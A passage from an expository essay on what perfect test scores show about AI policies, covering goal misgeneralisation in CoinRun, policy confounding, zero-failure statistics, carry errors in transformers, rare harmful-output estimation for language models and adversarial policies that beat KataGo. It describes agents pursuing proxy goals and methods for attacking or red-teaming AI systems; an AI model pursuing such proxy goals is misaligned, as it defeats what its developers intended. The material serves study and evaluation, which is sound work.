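Developers can remove irrelevant features from a policy's input, but only if they know which ones they are. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which four input features mattered for success and eight were only correlated with it. An ordinary agent could come to depend on the eight and fail when the experimenters replaced them with noise. An agent that received only the other four did almost equally well with and without the noise. But sometimes a policy needs the same feature that misleads it, so developers can't remove that feature.

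In the platform game CoinRun, the misleading feature was the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, where the only reward was 10 for touching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to avoid enemies and obstacles and reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random accessible place in each level. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin and carried on to the end.

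The agents' skill carried over, but the intended goal did not, because going right had earned as much reward in training as getting the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent on new problems but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or falls into a pit.

The researchers also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When only 2 per cent of the levels, or about 2,000, had one, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, since such an agent might still bump into it by accident. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so they had apparently learned something about the coin,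 though not enough to stop for it.

The agents might have learned to go to the wall, which was also always at the end, rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through.

Agents of this kind have two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. The actor favoured going right rather than reaching the coin, so someone who had inspected only the critic would have named the wrong rule for the agent's behaviour.

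### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

It takes some judgement to say that an agent "pursues a goal". Langosco and colleagues offer a definition that compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level. One treats the path as an attempt to maximise some reward, and the other treats it as the output of a fixed mechanism that responds to what is in front of it. Averaging over many possible rewards gives a probability *p*_agt(τ), and averaging over many mechanisms gives *p*_dev(τ). A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward on the new problems and, on average,

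$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with artificial paths instead of paths from trained policies. Some paths led efficiently to the goal's former location, and others wandered at random until they met a familiar route. Assuming the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability that a goal explained the path was 0.9999 for the efficient paths and 0.07 for the wandering ones. The definition worked as intended here, but the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

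The coin, the wall and the direction always went together in training, but an agent can learn the wrong goal from a weaker correlation. In another game, the agent was a mouse that collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

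### Levels on which two goals agree

Suppose a tester had kept the coin at the end of every CoinRun level and made the levels harder, with longer routes, wider gaps and more enemies. An agent that goes right would get the same score as an equally skilled agent that goes for the coin. A perfect score would be strong evidence of skill at running and jumping, but no evidence of which goal the agent had learned.

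Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ a proxy for it, such as going right. Write V^R(π; θ) for the average reward that policy π would earn on level θ under goal R. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

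$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is "distinguishing" if some policy can do as well as possible on the proxy and still fall short of the intended goal. CoinRun levels with the coin at the end are non-distinguishing for the proxy "go right", however difficult they are.

Bayes' rule shows what a perfect score on such levels is worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid \text{perfect})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{perfect})} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{coin})}{P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{right})}.$$

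For equally skilled policies, the last fraction is 1. If we thought the two goals were equally likely before the test, we should still think so afterwards, however many levels the test had.

The third premise therefore fails for this rival, however hard the levels are. An easy level with the coin near the start could distinguish the two goals, but a tester would have to think of the rival before deliberately adding such a level.

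### How many distinguishing levels does training need?

A few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that always pursues the proxy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove. Suppose rewards on each level lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. Such a policy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training guarantees only an average reward within ε of the best possible, and α is no greater than ε, training may end with that policy.

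Their experiments used three small grid games, and the share required varied widely. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, agents continued to favour the corner until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished going to the cheese from going to the corner. A version of the game with keys and chests needed about the same share. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun therefore does not predict the share needed in other games. It was also the smallest share above zero that Langosco's group tried in CoinRun.

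Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods in which a second program looks for levels with high regret, meaning those where the policy earns far less than the best possible reward. If the policy ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the program selects them more often. In that game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The researchers also prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will be within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels from the same space.

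The guarantee depends on training that finds such a policy, which current methods don't always do. The program can only select distinguishing levels if it comes across some or can create them by editing existing levels. It also has to estimate the best possible reward on each level. In the game with keys and chests, one method's estimates were so misleading that ordinary training did better. The approach also requires the reward to be correct on distinguishing levels. This is easy to arrange for cheese in a maze, but may be harder for a task whose designers have not considered the unusual cases.

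### Correlations that the policy creates

In CoinRun the designers caused the correlation by always putting the coin in the same place. A policy can also cause a correlation by itself, which *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls policy confounding.

The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal and −1 for reaching the other, with a small penalty for each step. A green or purple signal indicates the correct goal, but the agent sees it only once, at the start, so at first it has to remember the signal. After some training, the agent always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember.

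This habit works perfectly until something pushes the agent off its path. Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other, and it could no longer choose the correct goal. The agent could have followed the same sequence of positions in the original maze, but once trained, it never did.

To define the phenomenon, they write Φ(s) for the part of the situation *s* that the policy takes into account, here the location. Policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action *a*,

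$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the corresponding probabilities of what happens next differ. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent arrives in its usual way. On the right, "do" means that someone puts the agent in that location regardless of how it would normally get there. An agent that follows its habits always earns 1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. An agent that someone places at the green goal may earn 1 or lose 1.

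Scores on the icy maze rose at first under PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, but fell with more training as the agent settled into its routine. Scores on the original maze stayed high, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the decline. Agents trained by deep Q-learning, which also reuses experience from earlier policies, coped with the ice if they stored the last 100,000 experiences but did worse if they stored only 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also solved the problem in this maze, but was not enough in another game where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door.

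New or harder mazes would reveal such a habit only if they forced the agent off its usual paths. Even if the designers randomised everything they control, the correlation might still appear, because it comes from the agent's own actions.

A later paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), examines which training methods encourage such habits. It describes a hypothetical office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, and the robot goes for coffee through the printer room. It comes back with an unwanted photocopy because it had previously been in that room only to make copies.

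Suau compared agents trained on the estimated value Q of each action with agents trained on its advantage, which is Q minus the average value of the situation as the policy represents it. The advantage equals

$$\bigl(1 - P(s, a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\bigr),$$

where *P* is how often this situation and action occur among all those that look the same to the policy, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. A combination that makes up 90 per cent of cases gets a factor of 0.1, and one that makes up 10 per cent gets 0.9. Training on advantages therefore gives less weight to routine and more to rare exceptions, such as arriving at the door without the key. In three simple games, agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar paths and agents trained on Q did not.

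PPO normally uses advantages too, yet it produced the bad habits in the 2023 experiments. Suau found that the number of examples in each training step and rescaling the advantages also have a large effect, which may explain the difference. The exceptions can only receive extra weight if they occur during training, and an agent that has settled into a routine produces very few of them.

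## What a perfect score says about the failure rate

The fourth premise is that a perfect score means the policy almost never fails on problems of that kind. This premise is only about how often the policy fails, so it can be true even if the policy follows a shortcut or a habit. A perfect score puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound is above zero and depends on how many problems the test had.

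### No failures in n trials

Suppose a policy fails on a share *p* of the problems from some source, and a tester draws *n* problems independently from that source. The policy solves each one with probability 1 − *p*, so it solves all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the tester rules out any failure rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

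$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Problems solved without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of solving 50 more in a row at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99% |

Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 problems. The new limit is much tighter because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible score, while scores near 100 per cent vary less by chance.

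Doctors have long used the approximation 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than thirty patients without seeing a particular complication. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But a model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would still have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520 prompts.

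The 22 per cent in the table is pessimistic because it assumes the worst failure rate that the test allows. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such upper limits can mislead when people use them in further calculations, and recommend starting from an honest estimate of how likely each failure rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely beforehand, a policy that has solved 100 out of 100 problems has a 67 per cent (101/151) chance of solving the next 50. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 82 per cent from the same perfect score.

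The consequences of a clean record also depend on what happens after a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite kind of clean record, in which an AI agent fails every test of the steps in a dangerous task. In its example, the agent has failed all ten tests of each of four steps. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5 per cent confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that limit falls to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

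### What breaks the calculation

The formula requires independent problems, but test problems often come in families. Kaur corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of problems in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Suppose 1,000 problems come from 40 templates, 25 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the test is equivalent to roughly 294 independent problems, and the limit rises from 0.30 per cent to about 1 per cent. If problems from one template always succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 40 independent problems and the limit is 7.2 per cent. Kaur treats the correction as a rule of thumb because the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

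Retries change what the tester is counting. A policy that succeeds on 80 per cent of its attempts has practically no chance of solving 1,000 problems at the first try. If it gets ten independent tries at each problem and needs only one success, it has a 99.99 per cent chance of a perfect score. The limit of 0.30 per cent then applies to the chance of failing all ten tries at a problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that when AI companies report zero successes on dangerous tasks, some reports count tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times, and others count repeated attempts at one task. Neither count can simply replace *n* in the formula. Although retries make a record of no successes more reassuring, they make a perfect score less reassuring.

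The formula also assumes that the tester did not choose the policy for its score. If a team tests fifty versions and publishes the best, it can correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent by fifty, which raises the limit for 1,000 problems from 0.30 to 0.69 per cent. The correction works even if the versions tend to fail on the same problems. The team could also test the chosen version on new problems.

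Even then, the result applies to that version, not to the training method. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) describes training 729 networks on tasks such as binary addition. Many usually gave correct answers for numbers of 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few handled 2,000 bits without error. Someone who repeated the training once would probably not get a network that could do this.

Finally, the grader may accept wrong answers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) counts a language model's reply as correct if the right sum appears anywhere in it, even if its final answer is different. This deliberately lenient rule suits the paper's purpose of showing that models make mistakes, but it would be a poor rule for certifying a perfect score. If a grader misses half of all wrong answers, the true failure rate may be twice the limit, or 0.60 per cent for 1,000 problems. The limit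 also applies only to the policy with the harness used in the test (the software that feeds the policy inputs and carries out its actions), since a different harness can change the score.

### A policy that drops long carries

Even when none of these problems arises, a policy with a serious defect can get a perfect score. Suppose a policy adds column by column, as children learn to, but drops a carry that has passed through four columns each summing to nine. In 99,999 + 1, the units add up to ten and produce a carry. The carry passes through the other four columns, each 9 + 0, and should become the first digit of 100,000, but the policy drops it and answers 0.

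Now suppose a tester gives the policy random 20-digit sums in which every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to ten or more and so produce a carry, and 10 add up to exactly nine. The chance that a given column produces a carry and the next four all sum to nine is therefore 0.45 × 0.1⁴. The sequence can begin in any of the 16 columns that have at least four more to their left, so the policy fails on a random sum with a probability of about

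$$16 \times 0.45 \times 0.0001 = 0.00072,$$

or 0.07 per cent. Its chance of a perfect score on 1,000 such sums is 0.99928¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 49 per cent. The limit of 0.30 per cent is still correct, since the true failure rate is well below it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, the tester would need about 4,200 random sums, but 99,999 + 1 would be enough by itself.

The defect could easily remain after training. In a five-digit sum the sequence can begin only in the units column, so it occurs about once in 22,000 sums. A training set of 10,000 random five-digit sums would have a 64 per cent chance of containing no such case.

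Longer sums make this defect easier to find because they contain more places where it can appear. A random 100-digit sum has 96 places where the sequence can begin, so the policy would fail on about 0.43 per cent of such sums and have only a 1.3 per cent chance of a perfect score on 1,000 of them.

### Carry errors in trained networks

Trained networks have failed in much the same way. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, studied a network that applies the same local operation repeatedly to the digits of a sum. It solved more than 99 per cent of random sums much longer than any in training, even though a sum with one wrong digit in 100 counted as a failure. But most of the networks trained on decimal addition became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than about six digits, which hardly ever happens in random tests.

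Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem, because networks trained on 20-digit numbers usually learned to handle carries of length 20 but not 30. Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder 1,121 times with different random seeds and measured how long a carry had to be before the network failed half the time. This length was 7 to 9 digits in 94 per cent of the runs and at least 33 in 5.5 per cent, with a maximum of 112. Networks with nearly the same score on random sums could therefore differ greatly in the length of carry they handled.

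Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, can have the same weakness. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on five-digit sums. It handled 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column that sums to nine, but was unreliable on 445 + 555, where it passes through two. In a later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) reported that a model of this kind failed on 12,621 of a million test questions, or 1.26 per cent. A carry passes through at least two columns that sum to nine in 1.35 per cent of random five-digit sums. If the test questions were random, nearly all the failures could have come from this one weakness.

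Quirke and colleagues then used two-layer models and changed 60 per cent of the training data to include more rare cases, mainly long carries. Several models made no mistakes on a million questions. The study gives an upper limit of 3.69 failures per million for these models. This is slightly higher than the 3 from the rule of three because the study uses a two-sided interval, with only 2.5 per cent on each side. However, similar models were not equally reliable. In a million questions, the 13-digit adder failed once, the 14-digit adder 199 times and the 15-digit adder 10 times.

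Other transformers have been more accurate on sums with unusual carries. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested small models on sums such as 999 + 999, where every column produces its own carry. It reports that models with over 97 per cent accuracy on random sums generally remained accurate on these, though less so when adding three or four numbers. These sums are an easier test than 999 + 1, where one carry has to pass through every column.

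Large language models make carry errors too, but less predictably. Bie and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of equal length and give only the answer, using 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except for a model that could run code. In most errors, the model either shifted one number by a few places or got a "close carry" wrong, by carrying from a column that summed to 9 or failing to carry from one that summed to 10. Together these accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

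Bie and colleagues found that the close-carry errors roughly fitted a model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with probability *p*. A sum with *k* close carries then comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The imaginary policy instead always fails on 99,999 + 1 and never fails on a sum without a long carry. A tester can find random errors by repeating the same sums, but would find the policy's defect only if one of those sums contained a long carry.

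### One distribution at a time

The limit on the failure rate applies only to problems drawn from the same source as the test problems. For example, the policy that fails on 0.07 per cent of random sums gets 99,999 + 1 wrong. A program that counts by repeatedly adding 1 will always reach that sum, so the policy is certain to fail there.

DT-Net, the maze network that Knutson and colleagues tested, solved all 1,000 mazes in a test covering ten sizes. This result puts an upper limit on its failure rate of 0.30 per cent for that mixture, or 2.95 per cent for any single size. When the start could be anywhere in the maze, DT-Net failed on 28 per cent of the smallest mazes. Both limits can still be correct, because neither applies to mazes with other starting positions.

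Kaur proves that a clean result on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless something is known about how the two are related. For example, if no problem is more than *K* times as common in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most *K* times the failure rate there. With *K* = 10, a perfect score on 1,000 problems would limit the failure rate in use to 3 per cent. For the counting program *K* is enormous, because 99,999 + 1 is almost impossible to draw at random from all 20-digit sums.

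### Failures too rare to sample

A developer who wants to show by direct testing that a policy fails less than once in a million times needs about three million successes in a row. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing problems from a second distribution in which failures are more common, and then correcting for the change. If *P* is the original distribution, *Q* is the new one, and *h*(*x*) is 1 when the policy fails on problem *x* and 0 when it succeeds, then

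$$\text{failure rate under } P = \text{average over } Q \text{ of } \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x).$$

For example, a tester who suspects that long carries cause failures could draw five-digit sums in which each column sums to nine half the time instead of a tenth of the time. The policy would then fail once in 64 sums instead of once in 22,000. The tester would weight each failure by 0.00288, which is the probability of such a sum under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. A thousand sums would produce about 16 failures, so the estimated failure rate would be 16 × 0.00288/1,000, or about 0.0046 per cent, close to the true rate of 0.0045 per cent.

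In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the method to the answers a language model might give to one request. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, sample answers from that version, and weight each by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

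Their direct sampling also shows how little one answer per request reveals. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, an automatic judge found at least one harmful answer for 74 per cent of the requests. These figures depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any.

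For an unbiased estimate, the second distribution must be able to produce every failure that the original can. In practice, it must also produce them often enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, those answers get very large weights when they do appear. The estimate then varies widely or misses them altogether. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by sampling only from the original. The method periodically shifts sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, which requires some indication of how an answer will end.

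When the rare event depends on the input, importance sampling needs to find inputs that cause it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) proposes a method for cases where nobody can find such an input. The method splits the network's final internal activity into two parts, assumes that they vary independently, and combines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may cross the threshold for the rare output even if none of the thousand inputs did. But as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, the method ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated. If they depend on each other in some other way, the estimate may be biased.

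Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere took another approach and extrapolated from near-failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability *p* that each query in a test would produce an unwanted behaviour, even if the model's actual answer was harmless. They converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), that rises with *p*. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line,

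$$\ln(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to estimate the worst query's score among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which may not be true if attackers adapt. Because the line depends on only ten scores, it can shift with the choice of test queries. They checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test, but widely used models receive billions.

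The method would not work on the policy that drops carries. That policy either always or never fails on a given sum, so after a perfect score every measured failure probability is zero and there is no line to fit. If a network became less certain as carries grew longer, a tester who could see its probabilities would have some warning. Price and colleagues found the weakness in their networks more directly. They knew that carrying is the difficult part of addition, so they tested sums with longer and longer carries.

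## What robustness adds

The fifth premise is that a policy that solves the harder problems will also solve the others that the principle covers. This is a claim about robustness. Robustness means maintaining performance when the problems change in certain ways, so a claim of robustness must specify which changes it covers. DT-Net, the maze network, was robust to changes in the size of a maze but not to moving the start or adding loops.

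A perfect score on harder problems shows robustness to the changes the testers made. The fifth premise extends this to every change that keeps a problem within the principle's domain, but testers have usually tried only a few of those.

### Average and worst case

Suppose that floors in the game of rooms come in 20 equally common designs. A policy always finds the exit on 19 of them and never finds it on the other, whose rooms form a ring. Its average success rate is 95 per cent, but in the worst case its success rate is zero. If err_c(π) is the share of problems on which policy π fails under change *c*, and P(*c*) is how often that change occurs, then

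$$\text{average failure rate} = \sum_c P(c)\,\text{err}_c(\pi), \qquad \text{worst-case failure rate} = \max_c\, \text{err}_c(\pi).$$

If rings appeared on only one floor in 10,000, the policy's average success rate would be 99.99 per cent, but its worst case would be as bad as before. The average is the right measure when the floors are chosen at random. The worst case matters when somebody who wants the policy to fail can choose the floor, or when a single failure would do great harm.

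### A bound on the error after a shift

A theorem known as the Ben-David bound, after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, shows what we would need to know besides the test score. Let S be the source of the test problems and T the source of the problems that the policy will face in use. The policy's error on T is at most its error on S, plus a distance between the two sources, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both:

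$$\text{err}_T(h) \le \text{err}_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\bigl[\text{err}_S(h') + \text{err}_T(h')\bigr].$$

Here *h* is the rule that the policy follows, and *h′* is any rule that the network could have learned. Any two such rules give different answers at some rate on S and at some rate on T. The distance between S and T is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules.

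The proof compares the policy with the best single rule, *h\**. The policy can be wrong on a problem from T only if *h\** is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on T is at most their rate on S plus the distance between S and T. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and the distance gives the bound.

Suppose a network could learn only dead-end filling or a method that always finds the shortest path. The test mazes have no loops, so the two rules always agree there and both get a perfect score. In use, 30 per cent of the mazes contain a loop, and dead-end filling fails on all of those, so the distance is 0.30. The shortest-path method makes no mistakes on either source, so λ is zero. The bound is 0 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.30, which equals dead-end filling's failure rate. The same calculation works for CoinRun, where the two rules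 are going right and going for the coin.

The last term is above zero if no rule the network can learn does well on both sources. With a distance of 0.30 and a λ of 0.05, a policy that fails on 2 per cent of the test problems has a bound of 0.37, and even a policy that never fails on them has a bound of 0.35. (A perfect score on a finite test only shows that the error is probably close to zero.)

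The distance depends only on how often rules disagree, so developers can sometimes estimate it without marking any answers. They can't do this for λ, which depends on the right answers to the new problems.

For a large network, the bound is often useless. Suppose T contains only problems that S never produces, and the network could learn two rules that, like plus and quus, agree on all of S and disagree on all of T. Then the distance is 1, and the upper bound on the policy's failure rate on the new problems is 100 per cent. The policy may still succeed, because the bound covers the worst rule that fits the test, and training may well have produced a better one.

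*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for a change in which problems occur and a change in their right answers. Only the first change happens in the maze example. The second happens when a car that learned to drive in France is moved to Britain, where it must drive on the other side of a similar road. Even a perfect score on French roads would not make the second term smaller.

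### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. The best programs have passed hard tests. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and a later program, KataGo, beat ELF OpenGo. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it searches.

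In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Each opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The first opponent won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as was used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go.

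To address the objection that this is a technicality of the rules, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. They then trained another opponent, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captures it. This opponent won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the modified KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of games against the unmodified KataGo searching ten million positions per move.

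Both opponents play Go badly enough that human amateurs beat them. Human experts also learned the ring trick and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it, without help from a computer.

No program can play Go perfectly, so KataGo was bound to have some weaknesses. This one counts against the fifth premise because people can easily see it. The positions follow the ordinary rules of Go, and a novice can learn to defend them after a few minutes of explanation. KataGo's skill against strong players did not extend to positions that strong players had no reason to create.

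### Attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard well short of perfect play. The program must make no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and nobody should be able to beat it without a great deal of computation.

KataGo's developer had already set a small share of the training games, at first 0.08 per cent, to start from positions with the ring. Later versions defended well against the original opponent. But with further training, the opponent learned to use a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games without using a ring, when KataGo searched less but still enough to play at a superhuman level. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against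 repeating an earlier position kept KataGo from capturing one in return.

Tseng and colleagues then alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the opponents it had trained against. But they then trained a new opponent with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, and it won 81 per cent of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only meets an opponent that reasons exactly as it does.

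The rings in these attacks look much alike to people, who can defend against one about as easily as another. The defenders learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general, even after many training games in which the ring decided the result.

Searching for such weaknesses may also come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations in which a policy plays badly, without training an opponent.

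### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

Two policies with equally good test scores can behave differently even when nobody is attacking them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper shows, with examples from image recognition, medicine and language, that such models can behave very differently in use, even if they differ only in the random seed used in training.

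Later work found large differences of this kind in length generalisation, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), some transformers added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but accuracy varied widely across ten training runs that differed only in their seeds. The researchers also trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the training data. They concluded that the starting weights and the data order probably both affected length generalisation.

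*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that the starting weights alone can determine whether a transformer learns to add numbers longer than those it was trained to add. Its transformers were trained on addition with numbers of up to 16 digits and on related but simpler tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. Some could then add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, while others trained on the same data could not. Accuracy in that range also fluctuated during training, whereas accuracy on shorter numbers rose quickly and stayed high. Testing only the shorter sums would have revealed neither problem.

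One cause seems fairly simple. A transformer's attention step averages information from across the input, and an average over more items varies less. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) point out in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* that the later parts of the network therefore receive flatter signals on long inputs than they did in training. Rescaling the signals after the attention step made the networks considerably more accurate on two simple lookup tasks, but it reduced the shift from training without eliminating it.

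Harder tests are useful because 100-digit sums distinguish networks that score the same on short ones. Networks that pass the 100-digit test may still differ on 200-digit sums. Repeating the training with new seeds is one way to find out how much luck was involved.

### Scores that rise together

Most of the examples so far come from researchers who were looking for failures, so they may make the fifth premise look weaker than it is. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of many models before and after a shift in the data. On photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, the two accuracies were strongly correlated, so models that did better on familiar data generally did better on the new data too. This held for different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Recht and colleagues had seen the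 same pattern when they rebuilt ImageNet.

A harder test is therefore evidence about problems outside it. If one policy solves many more of the hard problems than another, we should usually expect it to do better on related problems too. This is consistent with underspecification, because models with the same test score can still differ on related problems, even when performance on the two is strongly correlated across models of very different accuracy.

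The correlation is weaker evidence that a policy will not fail. If models scoring 80, 90 and 95 per cent on an old test score 60, 75 and 82.5 per cent on a new one, the correlation is perfect, but extending the line gives a new score of 90 per cent for a model with 100 per cent on the old test. Once several models have perfect scores on the old test, it can no longer rank them.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a more recent case of skill carrying over. They report tests of language models on *Slay the Spire*, a card-based video game that is almost a decade old and that the models know a lot about. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its runs on this game and 35 per cent on a sequel from 2026. It won more often because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, not because the model had improved, but its success on the original did not come only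 from what it had read about that game.

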